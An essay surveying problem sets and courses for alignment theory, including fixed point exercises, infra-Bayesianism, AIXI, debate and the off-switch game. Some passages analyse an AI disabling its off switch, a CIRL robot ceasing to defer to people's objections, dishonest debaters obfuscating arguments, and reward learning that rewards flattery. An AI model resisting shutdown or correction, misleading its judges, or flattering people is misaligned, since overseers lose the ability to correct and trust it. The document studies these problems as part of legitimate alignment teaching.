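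The two sides could settle points like these by argument because they agreed on the rules of the example. They had more trouble agreeing on what the examples were about. A commenter, Lucius, argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so an agent that consistently follows Thornley's policy has complete preferences in practice. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and might change its behaviour, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Its trades alone don't show what it cares about, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to make an assumption.

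Even a sound money-pump argument for completeness might not establish how AI systems will behave. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, relying partly on the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley's agent violates this principle because its choices also depend on the options it has already turned down. A philosopher may call this irrational, but the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced systems won't behave this way. Thornley thinks they have good reason to, since it protects them from the money pump.

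Some critics thought Thornley was attacking a claim that few people held. One argued that attempts to build the most powerful possible agent would probably produce something close to a maximiser anyway, even if no theorem required it. Thornley said this could well be right. The main target was the idea that if people built a powerful agent with incomplete preferences, the threat of money pumps would later turn it into a maximiser. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) states a theorem for a much simpler world, in which each action has a fully predictable result and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Readers can check a proof in that setting, but they still have to decide how much a real AI system resembles it.

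### The argument returns in 2026

The dispute came up again in 2026 in the comments on Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel's *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. Thornley objected to a passage claiming that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it has a utility function, and was surprised that the materials didn't cite the 2023 post. Thornley thought the controversy had mostly ended in the post's favour, and cited Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of agency. Kosoy had called that form of the argument a "weak man", meaning a weaker version of a better argument. But Kosoy had meant this as a criticism of Thornley's post, and still thought there were good reasons to use expected utility theory.

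Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences is connected to the off switch. In 2015, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute tried to design a utility function for a machine that would let people turn it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best the researchers could do was make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Thornley thinks the researchers failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences. Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and later, which would therefore have little reason to interfere with the switch.

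One reader of the Iliad materials replied that Thornley's 2023 point was true and important, but suspected that people find the coherence argument convincing because the axioms seem to fit the work they want done. For example, a business that wants more profit already has a complete and transitive ranking of results. The reader asked for concrete examples of Thornley's agents doing such work well while people could still shut them down. To answer, someone would have to build such an agent, or describe one in enough detail for others to work out what it would do.

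## What do the problem sets written for agent foundations teach?

Students who want to practise on the off-switch game or money pumps have to make up most of their exercises from research papers and forum arguments. Researchers have written exercises for a few other parts of agent foundations. For example, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018), with help from Sam Eisenstat.

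People sometimes asked Garrabrant what mathematics to study before starting on agent foundations. One of Garrabrant's answers was to take the introductory class in every branch, because the later classes had been much less helpful. The other was to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Theorems about fixed points appear throughout mathematics, so Garrabrant considers the two answers nearly the same.

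The online sequence *Fixed Points* has three problem sets with 36 numbered items: 13 on topology, 13 on diagonalisation and 10 on iteration. Its introduction gives the total as about 30 exercises. Participants in a summer fellowship programme tested the exercises and caught mistakes before Garrabrant posted the sets.

### From a coloured path to a fixed point

The topology set begins with a row of points joined by edges. Each point is blue or green, the first is blue and the last is green. Students prove that an odd number of edges join points of different colours. In the path blue, green, green, blue, green, the colour changes on the first, third and fourth edges. An even number of changes would lead back to blue, so a path that ends in green must have an odd number. The next exercise needs only the fact that this number can't be zero.

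In that exercise, the student proves the intermediate value theorem. If a continuous function (one without jumps) is zero or less at x = 0 and zero or more at x = 1, it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1. The student cuts the interval into n equal pieces and colours each dividing point blue if the function is negative there and green if it is positive. If the function is zero at one of these points, the proof is done. Otherwise, some piece has one blue end and one green end. As n grows, these pieces shrink, and a standard theorem that Garrabrant supplies lets the student pick out a sequence of them that closes in on a single point. The function takes both negative and positive values arbitrarily close to that point, so it must be zero there because it has no jumps.

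Students then show that any continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. They apply the previous result to

h(x) = x − f(x)

At 0, h(x) = x − f(x) equals −f(0), which can't be positive, and at 1 it equals 1 − f(1), which can't be negative. So h is zero somewhere, and at that point f(x) = x. For example, if f(x) = 1 − x², then h is −0.04 at 0.6 and 0.19 at 0.7, so there is a fixed point between them. With pieces a tenth as long, the student can place it between 0.61 and 0.62. The exact answer is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The interval has to include 0 and 1, because without them f(x) = x/2 has no fixed point, since its only candidate is 0.

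The same argument works in two dimensions, with a triangle cut into smaller triangles and three colours in place of two. It leads to Brouwer's theorem, that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the student a principled way to choose when there are several fixed points. In one exercise, students look for a family of functions where any choice has to jump. One solver suggested

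f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(10(t − x)))

where t runs from 0 to 1. When t is 0, the only fixed point is very close to 1. When t is 0.5 there are three, near 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. A student who follows the highest one as t increases will lose it when t reaches about 0.68, and the only one left is close to 0. Game theory has a similar difficulty. A fixed point theorem guarantees that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, but a game may have several, and the theorem gives the players no help in settling on one.

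### One trick in several settings

Diagonalisation is easiest to see in a small table.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | yes | no | no |
| Row 2 | no | no | yes |
| Row 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, reads yes, no, yes. Swapping every answer gives no, yes, no. This new row can't be in the table, because it differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column and from the third row in the third. The same argument applied to infinite tables proves that a set always has more subsets than members.

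Students then use the same trick to prove that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. They also write a program that prints its own source code and prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that ordinary arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in a reference wiki for mathematicians, explains that several of these arguments are instances of one general result. Garrabrant leaves students to notice the resemblance, and ends the set by telling them to look back over the exercises and think about how they are related. Noticing such resemblances is very close to what Kuhn thought exercises were for, although the resemblances here are between pieces of established mathematics.

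In the iteration set, students apply a function repeatedly until the result settles. If they start with 0 and keep halving the number and adding 1, they get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the fixed point at 2. One exercise uses this idea to show that gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, converges quickly on smooth, bowl-shaped functions. Training a real network involves minimising a much more complicated function.

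### What the theorems are for

The topology set ends with Kakutani's theorem, which covers rules that assign a set of values to each point. For example, a rule might give every number below ½ the value 1, every number above ½ the value 0, and ½ itself the whole interval from 0 to 1. The only fixed point is ½, because it belongs to its own set. Kakutani proved that a fixed point always exists for rules on a closed, bounded, convex region, provided that each set is non-empty and convex and the rule's graph includes all its limit points.

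Researchers in agent foundations have used the theorem to study agents that reason about each other. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation will finish. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem. It correctly answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even when the program can consult the oracle. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

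Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This is the same fixed point as in the rule above. Kakutani's theorem is needed to show that one oracle can handle every such program at once.

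Probabilistic truth predicates have a similar origin. In the diagonalisation set, students prove Tarski's theorem, which rules out a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of its own language. Researchers looked for something nearly as good, a language that can describe the probabilities of its own sentences to within any margin of error, however small. For each way of assigning probabilities, there is a set of assignments that would describe it correctly. Kakutani's theorem shows that some assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly. Both this proof and the one for reflective oracles need an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, but the exercises cover only finitely many dimensions.

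The *Fixed Points* sequence also includes four research posts, one of which follows almost directly from an exercise. In the exercise, students show that there is no space X whose points can represent, in a continuous way, every continuous function from X to a circle. The proof uses the fact that rotating a circle moves every point. It fails for the interval from 0 to 1, where every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point, and Garrabrant asked whether a suitable X exists in that case. The points of X would stand for agents, each of which observes another agent and takes some action with a probability between 0 and 1. X would then contain an agent for every continuous way of responding to other agents. Anyone who had done the exercises could understand this question, but they would have had less practice at deciding whether real agents respond continuously to one another,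 or whether it matters.

### Who has used them

Garrabrant wrote that the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety" but are useful preparation for thinking about agent foundations. Much of their content appears in ordinary mathematics courses. A student stuck on Brouwer's theorem can read lecture notes such as Shapiro's *Fixated by Fixed Points*. Garrabrant thought a first course in each subject would be nearly enough, though this is still demanding for someone who has taken none of those courses, and suggested that local groups work through the problems together. One reader stuck on the many-dimensional version of the colouring problem asked for a hint, because learning the geometry seemed to lead too far from mathematics useful for AI risk.

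The posts come without solutions. Readers post their own in the comments, hidden behind spoiler tags, and other readers check them. The *fixed point theorems* page on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, lists 51 comments on the topology set and 12 on the iteration set. These comments work fairly well as an answer key. One reader pointed out that an exercise was probably misstated, and Garrabrant corrected it. In another exchange, a reader pointed out a gap in someone's proof, and the person who wrote it agreed but didn't know how to fix it. A student who finds that exchange has to look further down for a better proof. Evan Chen, a mathematics textbook author who blogs as vEnhance, recommends writing full solutions, especially to difficult problems, but expects that most authors won't have the time.

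MIRI recommended the exercises in a March 2019 update to Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, for readers who wanted a specific problem set to work on. A June 2022 update suggested other starting points, though the earlier advice is still on the page. In December 2022, someone who had spent six months studying alignment on a grant also recommended the exercises, in *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research*. These recommendations show that people valued the exercises, but they are poor evidence that the exercises improved anyone's research.

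Some of the people who solved the exercises had doubts too. One reader wrote out answers to the first eleven topology exercises and called the posts "really quite helpful", but was sceptical that they would help with alignment. Both opinions can be right, because the exercises teach people to write proofs and to recognise a fixed point argument in a research paper, and a student can enjoy learning both skills without going on to use either. Fixed points are central to Garrabrant's way of thinking about agent foundations, as the introduction to the exercises acknowledges, and a researcher with a different approach might choose other mathematics.

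### Betting on a coin with an unknown bias

Vanessa Kosoy's approach starts from learning theory. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Most guarantees about how well it will learn assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent that is part of the world can hardly satisfy this assumption, since a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and its model.

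Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem, and Kosoy discussed it in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. An ordinary Bayesian uses one probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of them. It values each option by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4, because in the worst case heads has a probability of 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on tails is also worth 0.4, because in its worst case heads has a probability of 0.6. But someone who holds both bets will certainly receive 1, so together they are worth 1, more than the sum of their separate values. In general, a bet that pays a on heads and b on tails is worth

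V = min(0.4a + 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.4b)

Ordinary expected values for the two bets would have to add up to 1. An infra-Bayesian has to give up that rule, and a student needs to work out which rules still hold.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) follows Garrabrant's model and is meant to guide students through inventing most of the basic theory of infra-Bayesianism for themselves. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had heard that the original posts on the theory were interesting but formidable, and thought people would never learn to write their own proofs just by reading. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary to Appel's draft.

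The early problems are about curves. Students show, for example, that a continuous concave function, one whose graph never bends upwards, equals at each point the lowest value among the straight lines that lie on or above it. The formula for the coin is also concave, since V is the lower of two linear expressions. For bets, concavity means that a mixture is worth at least the average of what its parts are worth. Half of the heads bet plus half of the tails bet pays 0.5 whatever happens, while either bet alone is worth 0.4. By the end, students have worked through what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. Roughly, it shows that any way of valuing bets that obeys certain conditions, including concavity, amounts to taking the worst case over a suitable set of measures, which are a slight generalisation of probability distributions. One solver recognised this at the last problem,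 writing "Oh hey, worst case selection!"

These are derivation exercises, because the proofs are about a formalism created for alignment. They assume more mathematics than the coin example does, and some readers wanted more help. One warned that students without experience of proofs might get hopelessly stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't. At least one reader published a complete set of solutions on a blog and asked others to find the mistakes. Other readers found mistakes in the problem sheet itself, including a missing condition in its definition of a vector space.

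Another writer produced an introduction at roughly the level of a high-school probability class, with calculations for students to do and answers at the back. The coin problem would fit easily in it. The writer posted it before finishing the answer sheet, described it as about 80% done, and warned readers to expect errors and blanks.

### When the worst case is a meteor

A student can prove the theorem without asking whether an agent should plan for the worst case, a question that readers of Kosoy and Appel's work have raised. One pointed out that, in the worst case, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses what to do on that basis. Another wondered how the theory would treat a gambler who is choosing between slot machines and might be hit by a meteor.

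Appel's answer depends on how the agent represents the danger. Suppose one machine pays 6 on average and another pays 4, a meteor would make both worthless, and a phone call to say goodbye to family is worth 1 either way. If the agent gives the meteor an ordinary probability of 5%, the first machine is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, the second 3.8 and the call 1. The agent plays the first machine, as it would have if it had never thought of meteors. But if the agent has no probability for the meteor and judges each option by its worst case, both machines are worth 0 and the call is still worth 1, so the agent makes the call.

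An examiner can mark either calculation, but choosing between them takes judgement, as does deciding which dangers belong in the set for a real AI system. Appel has said that the exercises contain less motivation and philosophy than the original posts, much as a functional analysis textbook is written for readers who already want to learn the subject. That is a reasonable way to write a problem sheet, but a student who has only done the exercises will have had little practice defending or criticising the theory.

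The theory has also kept changing. Its developers no longer recommend the original *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to beginners, partly because its notation is obsolete, and a newer sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, explains the basics again. Unlike exercises on Brouwer's theorem, exercises on a young formalism have to be revised as it changes, and few people know infra-Bayesianism well enough to do that.

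Organisers who lack such material have found it very hard to produce. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) describes a programme planned as five weeks of work on the hard parts of alignment. Writing research guides for its tracks took far more reading and mathematics than expected, even for the more technical team members, and helped delay the start by two weeks. Of the 298 people who signed up, about 15 took part. The organiser blamed the late, disorganised start, and plans to begin next time with a reading list and links to existing material, including the Infra-Exercises.

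### A course built around homework

In 2025 Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, taught an online course on the learning theory that comes before infra-Bayesianism. Szucs had written a set of questions for an AI safety workshop the previous summer. After the workshop, Szucs and a co-organiser, Kōshin, decided to design a course that would teach people enough to answer the questions. They soon realised it would be very long, so they tried out a six-week first part.

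In *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course*, Gergely and Kōshin described a course in which each week would have an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and a problem set that took about two hours. They centred the course on the problem sets because, in their experience, these got people to the point of using the material. Participants paid $200 and could earn it all back, at $25 for each week they attended and $50 for finishing.

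The topics included sample complexity, which is how many examples a learner needs. A standard first problem has a learner choosing among 1,000 rules for sorting emails, one of which is always right. The learner discards any rule that makes a mistake on an example. How many random examples are enough to be 99% sure that every remaining rule is wrong on at most 5% of emails? A rule that is wrong more often than that has less than a 0.95^m chance of surviving m examples. There are fewer than 1,000 such rules, so it is enough that

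1,000 × 0.95^m ≤ 0.01

which holds once m reaches 225. A student can check every step of this. The calculation also depends on one of the 1,000 rules being perfect, the same kind of assumption that infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid, so the homework gives students a reason to want the later theory.

The organisers expected the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major, though not a degree. Applicants had to submit written answers to two questions, one intended to be fairly straightforward and the other challenging. Gergely and Kōshin encouraged partial solutions and asked people not to post answers publicly. They wanted a group of similar ability and used the answers to decide how hard to make the course.

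The organisers reported a very promising number of applications, which shows interest in the course but not how many people finished it or what they learned. Kosoy later posted recordings of the lectures and homework discussions online in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, with links to the notes and homework, so anyone can work through the material alone. An organiser wrote under the post that they had no plans to run the course again. Kosoy recommends the material to people who need to catch up before doing research on learning theory for alignment, and suggests that those who feel ready apply for a research fellowship.

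## What does a full course of theory exercises look like?

Szucs's online course covered a single branch of theory. In April 2026, 16 people studied a much larger part of the field in four weeks at the first Iliad Intensive in London. The organiser, Iliad, is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment that also runs a conference series. It chose the 16 from 40 applicants, mainly for their mathematical expertise, and gave each of them $5,000 towards travel and housing. They attended from ten to six, five days a week, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. The sessions were a mix of lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises.

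Lang and colleagues published the materials in May, partly so that others could study them alone. About 20 people contributed. The materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions, so students who get stuck on a proof don't have to look for one in a comment thread. Each module takes a day and lists its prerequisites and learning goals. The published version has 19 modules in five clusters, compared with 20 modules in the April timetable, and adds a guide to what students should know beforehand.

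| Cluster | Modules |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Introduction to alignment; alignment in practice; reward learning theory |
| Learning | Principles of learning; mysteries of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | Machine learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; abstractions and latents |
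| Agency | Reinforcement learning; idealised agency; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | Debate; steganography and backdoors; worst-case interpretability |

### One fact, learned two ways

On the reinforcement learning day, students chose between a sheet of proofs and the first day of ARENA's reinforcement learning material, which is mostly coding. The two options cover many of the same topics.

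Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 at every step, and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A program can find this value without adding up the series. It starts with any estimate V and keeps replacing it with 1 + 0.9V. Starting from 0, the estimates are

0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439, …

and their distances from 10 are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. Each error is 0.9 times the last.

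Students who choose coding write updates like this in Python for gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent moves around, and can watch the numbers settle. They also implement Q-learning and SARSA, two methods that estimate values by trial and error when the program isn't given the rules of its environment.

Students who choose the proofs show why the numbers have to settle. When there are many situations, or states, the program keeps an estimate for each. Call the update T, the discount γ, and the probability of moving from state s to state s′ P(s′|s). For any two sets of estimates, V and W,

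|TV(s) − TW(s)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s) (V(s′) − W(s′))| ≤ γ max |V − W|

The rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between V and W. That average can't be larger than the largest difference. If W holds the true values, which the update leaves unchanged, then each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. Garrabrant's iteration exercises use the same kind of argument.

The proof covers only the largest error. Suppose, for example, that the system alternates between state A, where it earns 1, and state B, where it earns 0. With a discount of 0.9, A is worth about 5.26 and B about 4.74. If both estimates start at 0, the first update raises A's to 1 and leaves B's at 0. A coding student who printed only B's estimate might start looking for a bug. A student who had done the proof would check the larger error, which has fallen from 5.26 to 4.74, as it should.

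The proof also shows how many updates the program needs. In the first example, the error falls below 0.01 after 66 updates. If the discount were 0.99, the true value would be 100 and the program would need 917 updates. With no discount, the estimates would go 1, 2, 3 and so on, without converging.

One theorem on the proof sheet is that Q-learning converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and makes suitably smaller corrections over time. By running the program, the coding students learn things the proof leaves out, such as how slow convergence can be and whether their code does what the equation requires. Both groups can check their work, so a course can use either proofs or code and still have an answer key.

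### Proving theorems about AIXI

Reinforcement learning is a standard subject, so exercises on it count as background. The idealised agency module has students prove theorems about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI has a list of environments it might be in, each with a starting weight, and takes the actions that would earn the most reward on the weighted average. The list usually includes every environment a computer program could describe, which is why no real computer can run AIXI exactly.

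AIXI's prediction is

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e | a)

where a is the sequence of actions it takes, e is what it observes and earns, ν is an environment on the list and w(ν) is that environment's starting weight. Students first prove some facts about such mixtures and show that a best way of acting exists. They then work up to three main results: AIXI's predictions converge on the truth for the actions it actually takes, deterministic environments can't fool it, and it learns to do well in environments where learning is possible.

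A deterministic environment, one with no element of chance, can surprise AIXI only a limited number of times. Suppose every environment on the list is deterministic and the true one has a starting weight of 1/8. Whenever AIXI sees something it gave a probability of a half or less, it rules out environments holding at least half of the remaining weight. It never rules out the true one, so the remaining weight can't fall below 1/8, and AIXI can be this surprised at most three times.

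The first result covers only the actions that AIXI takes. Suppose a left-hand button gives a reward of 0.5 each time. A right-hand button either gives a reward of 1 each time or breaks the machine, after which neither button gives any reward. If AIXI gives the good possibility a weight of 0.4, pressing right is worth 0.4 a step on average and pressing left is worth 0.5. So it presses left, learns nothing about the right button, and faces the same choice at the next step. It predicts the left button's rewards perfectly forever, even if the right button would have given twice as much. The third result doesn't help here because no way of acting does well in both environments. An agent has to press right to get the higher reward, but doing so loses all future reward if the button breaks the machine.

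The theorems also assume that the true environment is on the list, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid.

The second half of the day is about preferences. Students learn which axioms let someone describe an agent as maximising utility, expected utility or expected discounted reward, and what happens when some of those axioms don't hold. For instance, an agent that wouldn't accept any chance of death for any sum of money violates continuity. If it prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, it will keep the $1 rather than take a gamble that pays $2 but carries some chance of death, however small that chance is.

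The AIXI half closely follows a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The 500-page book suits students near the end of an undergraduate degree and includes a long chapter on the mathematics they need. Readers implement algorithms that approximate AIXI and compare their results with those in the book. It ends with philosophical questions about whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether somebody inevitably will, and what might follow.

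Hutter set exercises on this theory long before the book came out. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, his 2006 course at the University of Helsinki, students had to solve problems worth 128 points, an estimated 15 to 30 hours of work. An exercise with a difficulty rating of x earned 2^(x/5) points, so a student could reach 128 with either one problem rated 35 or 32 problems rated 10. Students could also get credit for innovative ideas that didn't fully solve a problem. In another of his courses, *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* at the Australian National University, students do theoretical exercises in the first half. They then work in groups to apply approximations of the theory to small games such as tic-tac-toe.

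### Agent foundations in a day

The agent foundations module fits six subjects into one day, little more than an hour for each. They include the coherence arguments that Thornley objected to, ways of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and decision theories for agents whose choices others can predict. Another is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can also prove P. When P is "0 = 1", this gives the incompleteness theorem from Garrabrant's diagonalisation set, because a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove that 0 = 1.

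Researchers in agent foundations use Löb's theorem to study self-modification. For example, an AI system might build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will use the same axioms and take only actions that it can prove safe. To approve the successor without working out every future action in advance, the first system must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it still has to check each action in advance.

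Every step of this can be set as an exercise. The obstacle's importance is harder to judge if developers never build a system that requires a proof before changing itself.

### Checking a long argument with a short one

The debate module is about how people can judge AI systems' work when they can't check it themselves, which is already a problem. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person with much less time or ability decides which one is right.

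Suppose one system gives 5,000,000 as the total of a list of a million numbers, and its opponent disagrees. The judge has no time to add the numbers, so the first system has to give a separate total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, then either the two totals don't add up to 5,000,000, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the first system has to split that half in the same way. After at most 20 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge checks against the list. If the original total was right, the first system can give correct totals in every round, and its opponent will find no error.

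Students prove much more general versions of this result. One is that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Another is that debate with cross-examination can settle problems in NEXP, a class at least as large.

The proofs assume that a debater can find the faulty half. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. The module covers these obfuscated arguments and a newer form of debate, the prover-estimator approach. It also covers a safety case from the UK's AI Security Institute, which sets out how developers could show that a system trained by debate is safe, and the problems the case leaves open. Students can practise on the theorem and then ask whether the safety case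 depends on any of the theorem's assumptions.

### How much of the course is judgement?

Judging by Lang and colleagues' descriptions, ten of the 19 modules are mainly derivation: reward learning, data attribution, computational mechanics, abstractions, idealised agency, agent foundations, world models, debate, steganography and worst-case interpretability. Seven are mainly background, including reinforcement learning, machine learning engineering and most of the learning cluster. The remaining two, which introduce alignment and current practice, are mainly surveys of methods and opinions. The boundaries are rough. Singular learning theory, for example, would count as derivation for anyone who sees it as a theory of alignment rather than of learning in general.

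No module consists mainly of judgement exercises, but several get to a question of judgement by way of a calculation. The reward learning module is a good example. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then working out a reward from their choices. The module assumes that people choose according to

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

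where r_A and r_B are the rewards that A and B deserve. If people choose A 73% of the time, A deserves about 1 more than B. Under this assumption, students can show that training on comparisons gives the right objective. They then discuss how real people depart from it, for instance when a task is too hard for them to evaluate. If people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, the same formula will give flattery a reward of 1. A solution sheet can confirm that calculation, but it can't say how often people's choices are wrong in this way or what developers should do about it.

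In the worst-case interpretability module, students look at proofs that a simplified description of a neural network is accurate, and find that even for simple models the guarantees become too weak to be useful. This is good evidence that a formalism requiring guarantees for every possible input is too strict. The module then suggests looking for a standard between worst-case and average-case, but leaves open what that standard should be.

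Students also practise making judgements without a calculation. The interpretability day ends with a group discussion of the major criticisms of the field, and other sessions include discussions with or without set questions. Students can learn a lot from these discussions, especially if the person leading them knows the research well, but the discussions depend on that person in a way that the proofs don't.

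### What the first students thought

Participants in the April course liked it overall and recommended it to others, and most thought it would be hard to find the same experience elsewhere. Some questioned the choice of topics, and some complained about the teaching, which Lang and colleagues accept didn't consistently meet the standard they wanted. During the course, Iliad noticed that students liked exercises, coding, and having a variety of activities in a day. This is encouraging for anyone writing problem sheets, but it doesn't show whether the students became better at research.

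Iliad soon expanded the programme. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) lists four more courses after one in London in June: a three-week course in Berkeley in August, then four-week courses in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a cohort size of around 35, about twice the size of the first cohort.

The course also lets students show what they can do. Iliad said from the start that excellent performance could lead to a place on its research fellowship, which pairs each fellow with a mentor for about three months. In August, Iliad (2026) added three more fellowship cohorts and timed two of them to begin alongside the October and November Intensives. A mentor who has seen a student work through a month of proofs knows more about that student than one who has only read an application. But the proofs are mostly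 evidence of mathematical ability, which Iliad already selects for when it admits people to the course.

### Where this leaves the complaint about exercises

Alignment theory now has textbook exercises, and may always have had some. A student with the right background can spend a month on them and check the answers, and students of AIXI could do something similar 20 years ago. A claim that the field lacks exercises therefore needs to specify which kind.

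It is too early to say whether the Intensive's problems will become exemplars in Kuhn's sense. Somebody has put the materials on the reading list for another programme, the Dovetail fellowship, and reported that people really liked them. The Intensive also covers some of the same topics as Aaron Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026. Both include debate and learning from human preferences, but Roth approaches the second through Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. If independent teachers keep choosing the same problems, newcomers will come to share a set of examples, just as physics students all learn the pendulum.

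Roth's outline also includes the off-switch game and, in its last unit, "assumption audits". A student who audited the off-switch game could check what happens when each assumption on their list changes, but would need another way to find out whether they had missed the assumption most likely to fail in a real system.

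## Can conceptual judgement be practised through set problems?

Finding the assumption most likely to fail is an exercise in judgement, and a few alignment researchers have tried to set problems of this kind. AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* (2022) lists a few dozen for people who already know the material in an introductory course. Ngo rated most of them from one to three stars for difficulty, but hadn't tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings might therefore be well off. The exercises include both standard machine learning knowledge and open research questions.

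A few of the problems have ordinary answers. In one, Mr A and Mr B have three gloves each, and any two gloves make a pair that sells for $5. Students have to find the core, which is every way of sharing the money that leaves neither man better off on his own. Each man can make $5 alone and they can make $15 together, so the core is any split of the $15 that gives each at least $5.

Another exercise is to predict the result of an experiment. Researchers kept insects in separate groups and selected for smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their own breeding. In the best-known version, which used flour beetles, the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and young. Students can look up the result after making their prediction and see whether they had expected a kinder outcome. The exercise tests judgement, but it has an answer key because researchers have run the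 experiment.

The exercises closest to conceptual research seldom have a set answer. For example, *Reward is Enough* claims that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence, and students have to decide whether its argument holds up. Ngo wasn't sure that some of the exercises he included were worth doing, and told students to keep asking whether each one was useful.

### One question and three answers

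In a two-star item, students have to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't solve the alignment problem. In CIRL, a person and a robot both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to work it out from the person's behaviour, much as it does in the off-switch game.

Ngo linked to an answer, but one reader who followed the link had great difficulty seeing its relevance. The answer relied on several assumptions about agents and utility functions, and the reader couldn't connect them to any reason to think a robot trained this way would be dangerous.

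The problem of fully updated deference is a well-known argument of that type. Like the robot in the off-switch game, a CIRL robot has a reason to listen to people only while it is unsure what they want. Once it has learned all it thinks it can, it acts on its best estimate of what they want, even if they object. The reader's complaint would apply here too, because people have little to fear from the robot if its estimate is right. The argument works only if there is also a reason to expect the estimate to be wrong. A June 2022 post that links to Ngo's list concluded that fully updated deference isn't a strong argument against building machines that are uncertain about their goals.

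In the comments on *Alignment research exercises*, the same reader gave a different answer. A CIRL robot can learn only as much as its human overseer can teach it, so CIRL might solve the problem of learning from a teacher, but that is only one part of alignment.

Rachel Freedman, an alignment researcher, has pointed to another weakness in a forum discussion. The robot needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, and the model may be wrong. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether someone prefers to go to bed early or late. It starts undecided and assumes that people do what they prefer on 90% of nights. The person would rather sleep early but gets caught up in television, and stays up late on seven nights out of ten. Each late night multiplies the odds in favour of "late" by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each early night divides them by 9. After ten nights the odds are

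9⁷ / 9³ = 6,561 to 1

in favour of the wrong answer, and more evidence of the same kind will only make the robot surer. If the person protests and the robot counts the protest as one more early night, the odds fall to 729 to 1. This supplies the reason that the argument about deference was missing, since the robot stops listening while it is badly mistaken.

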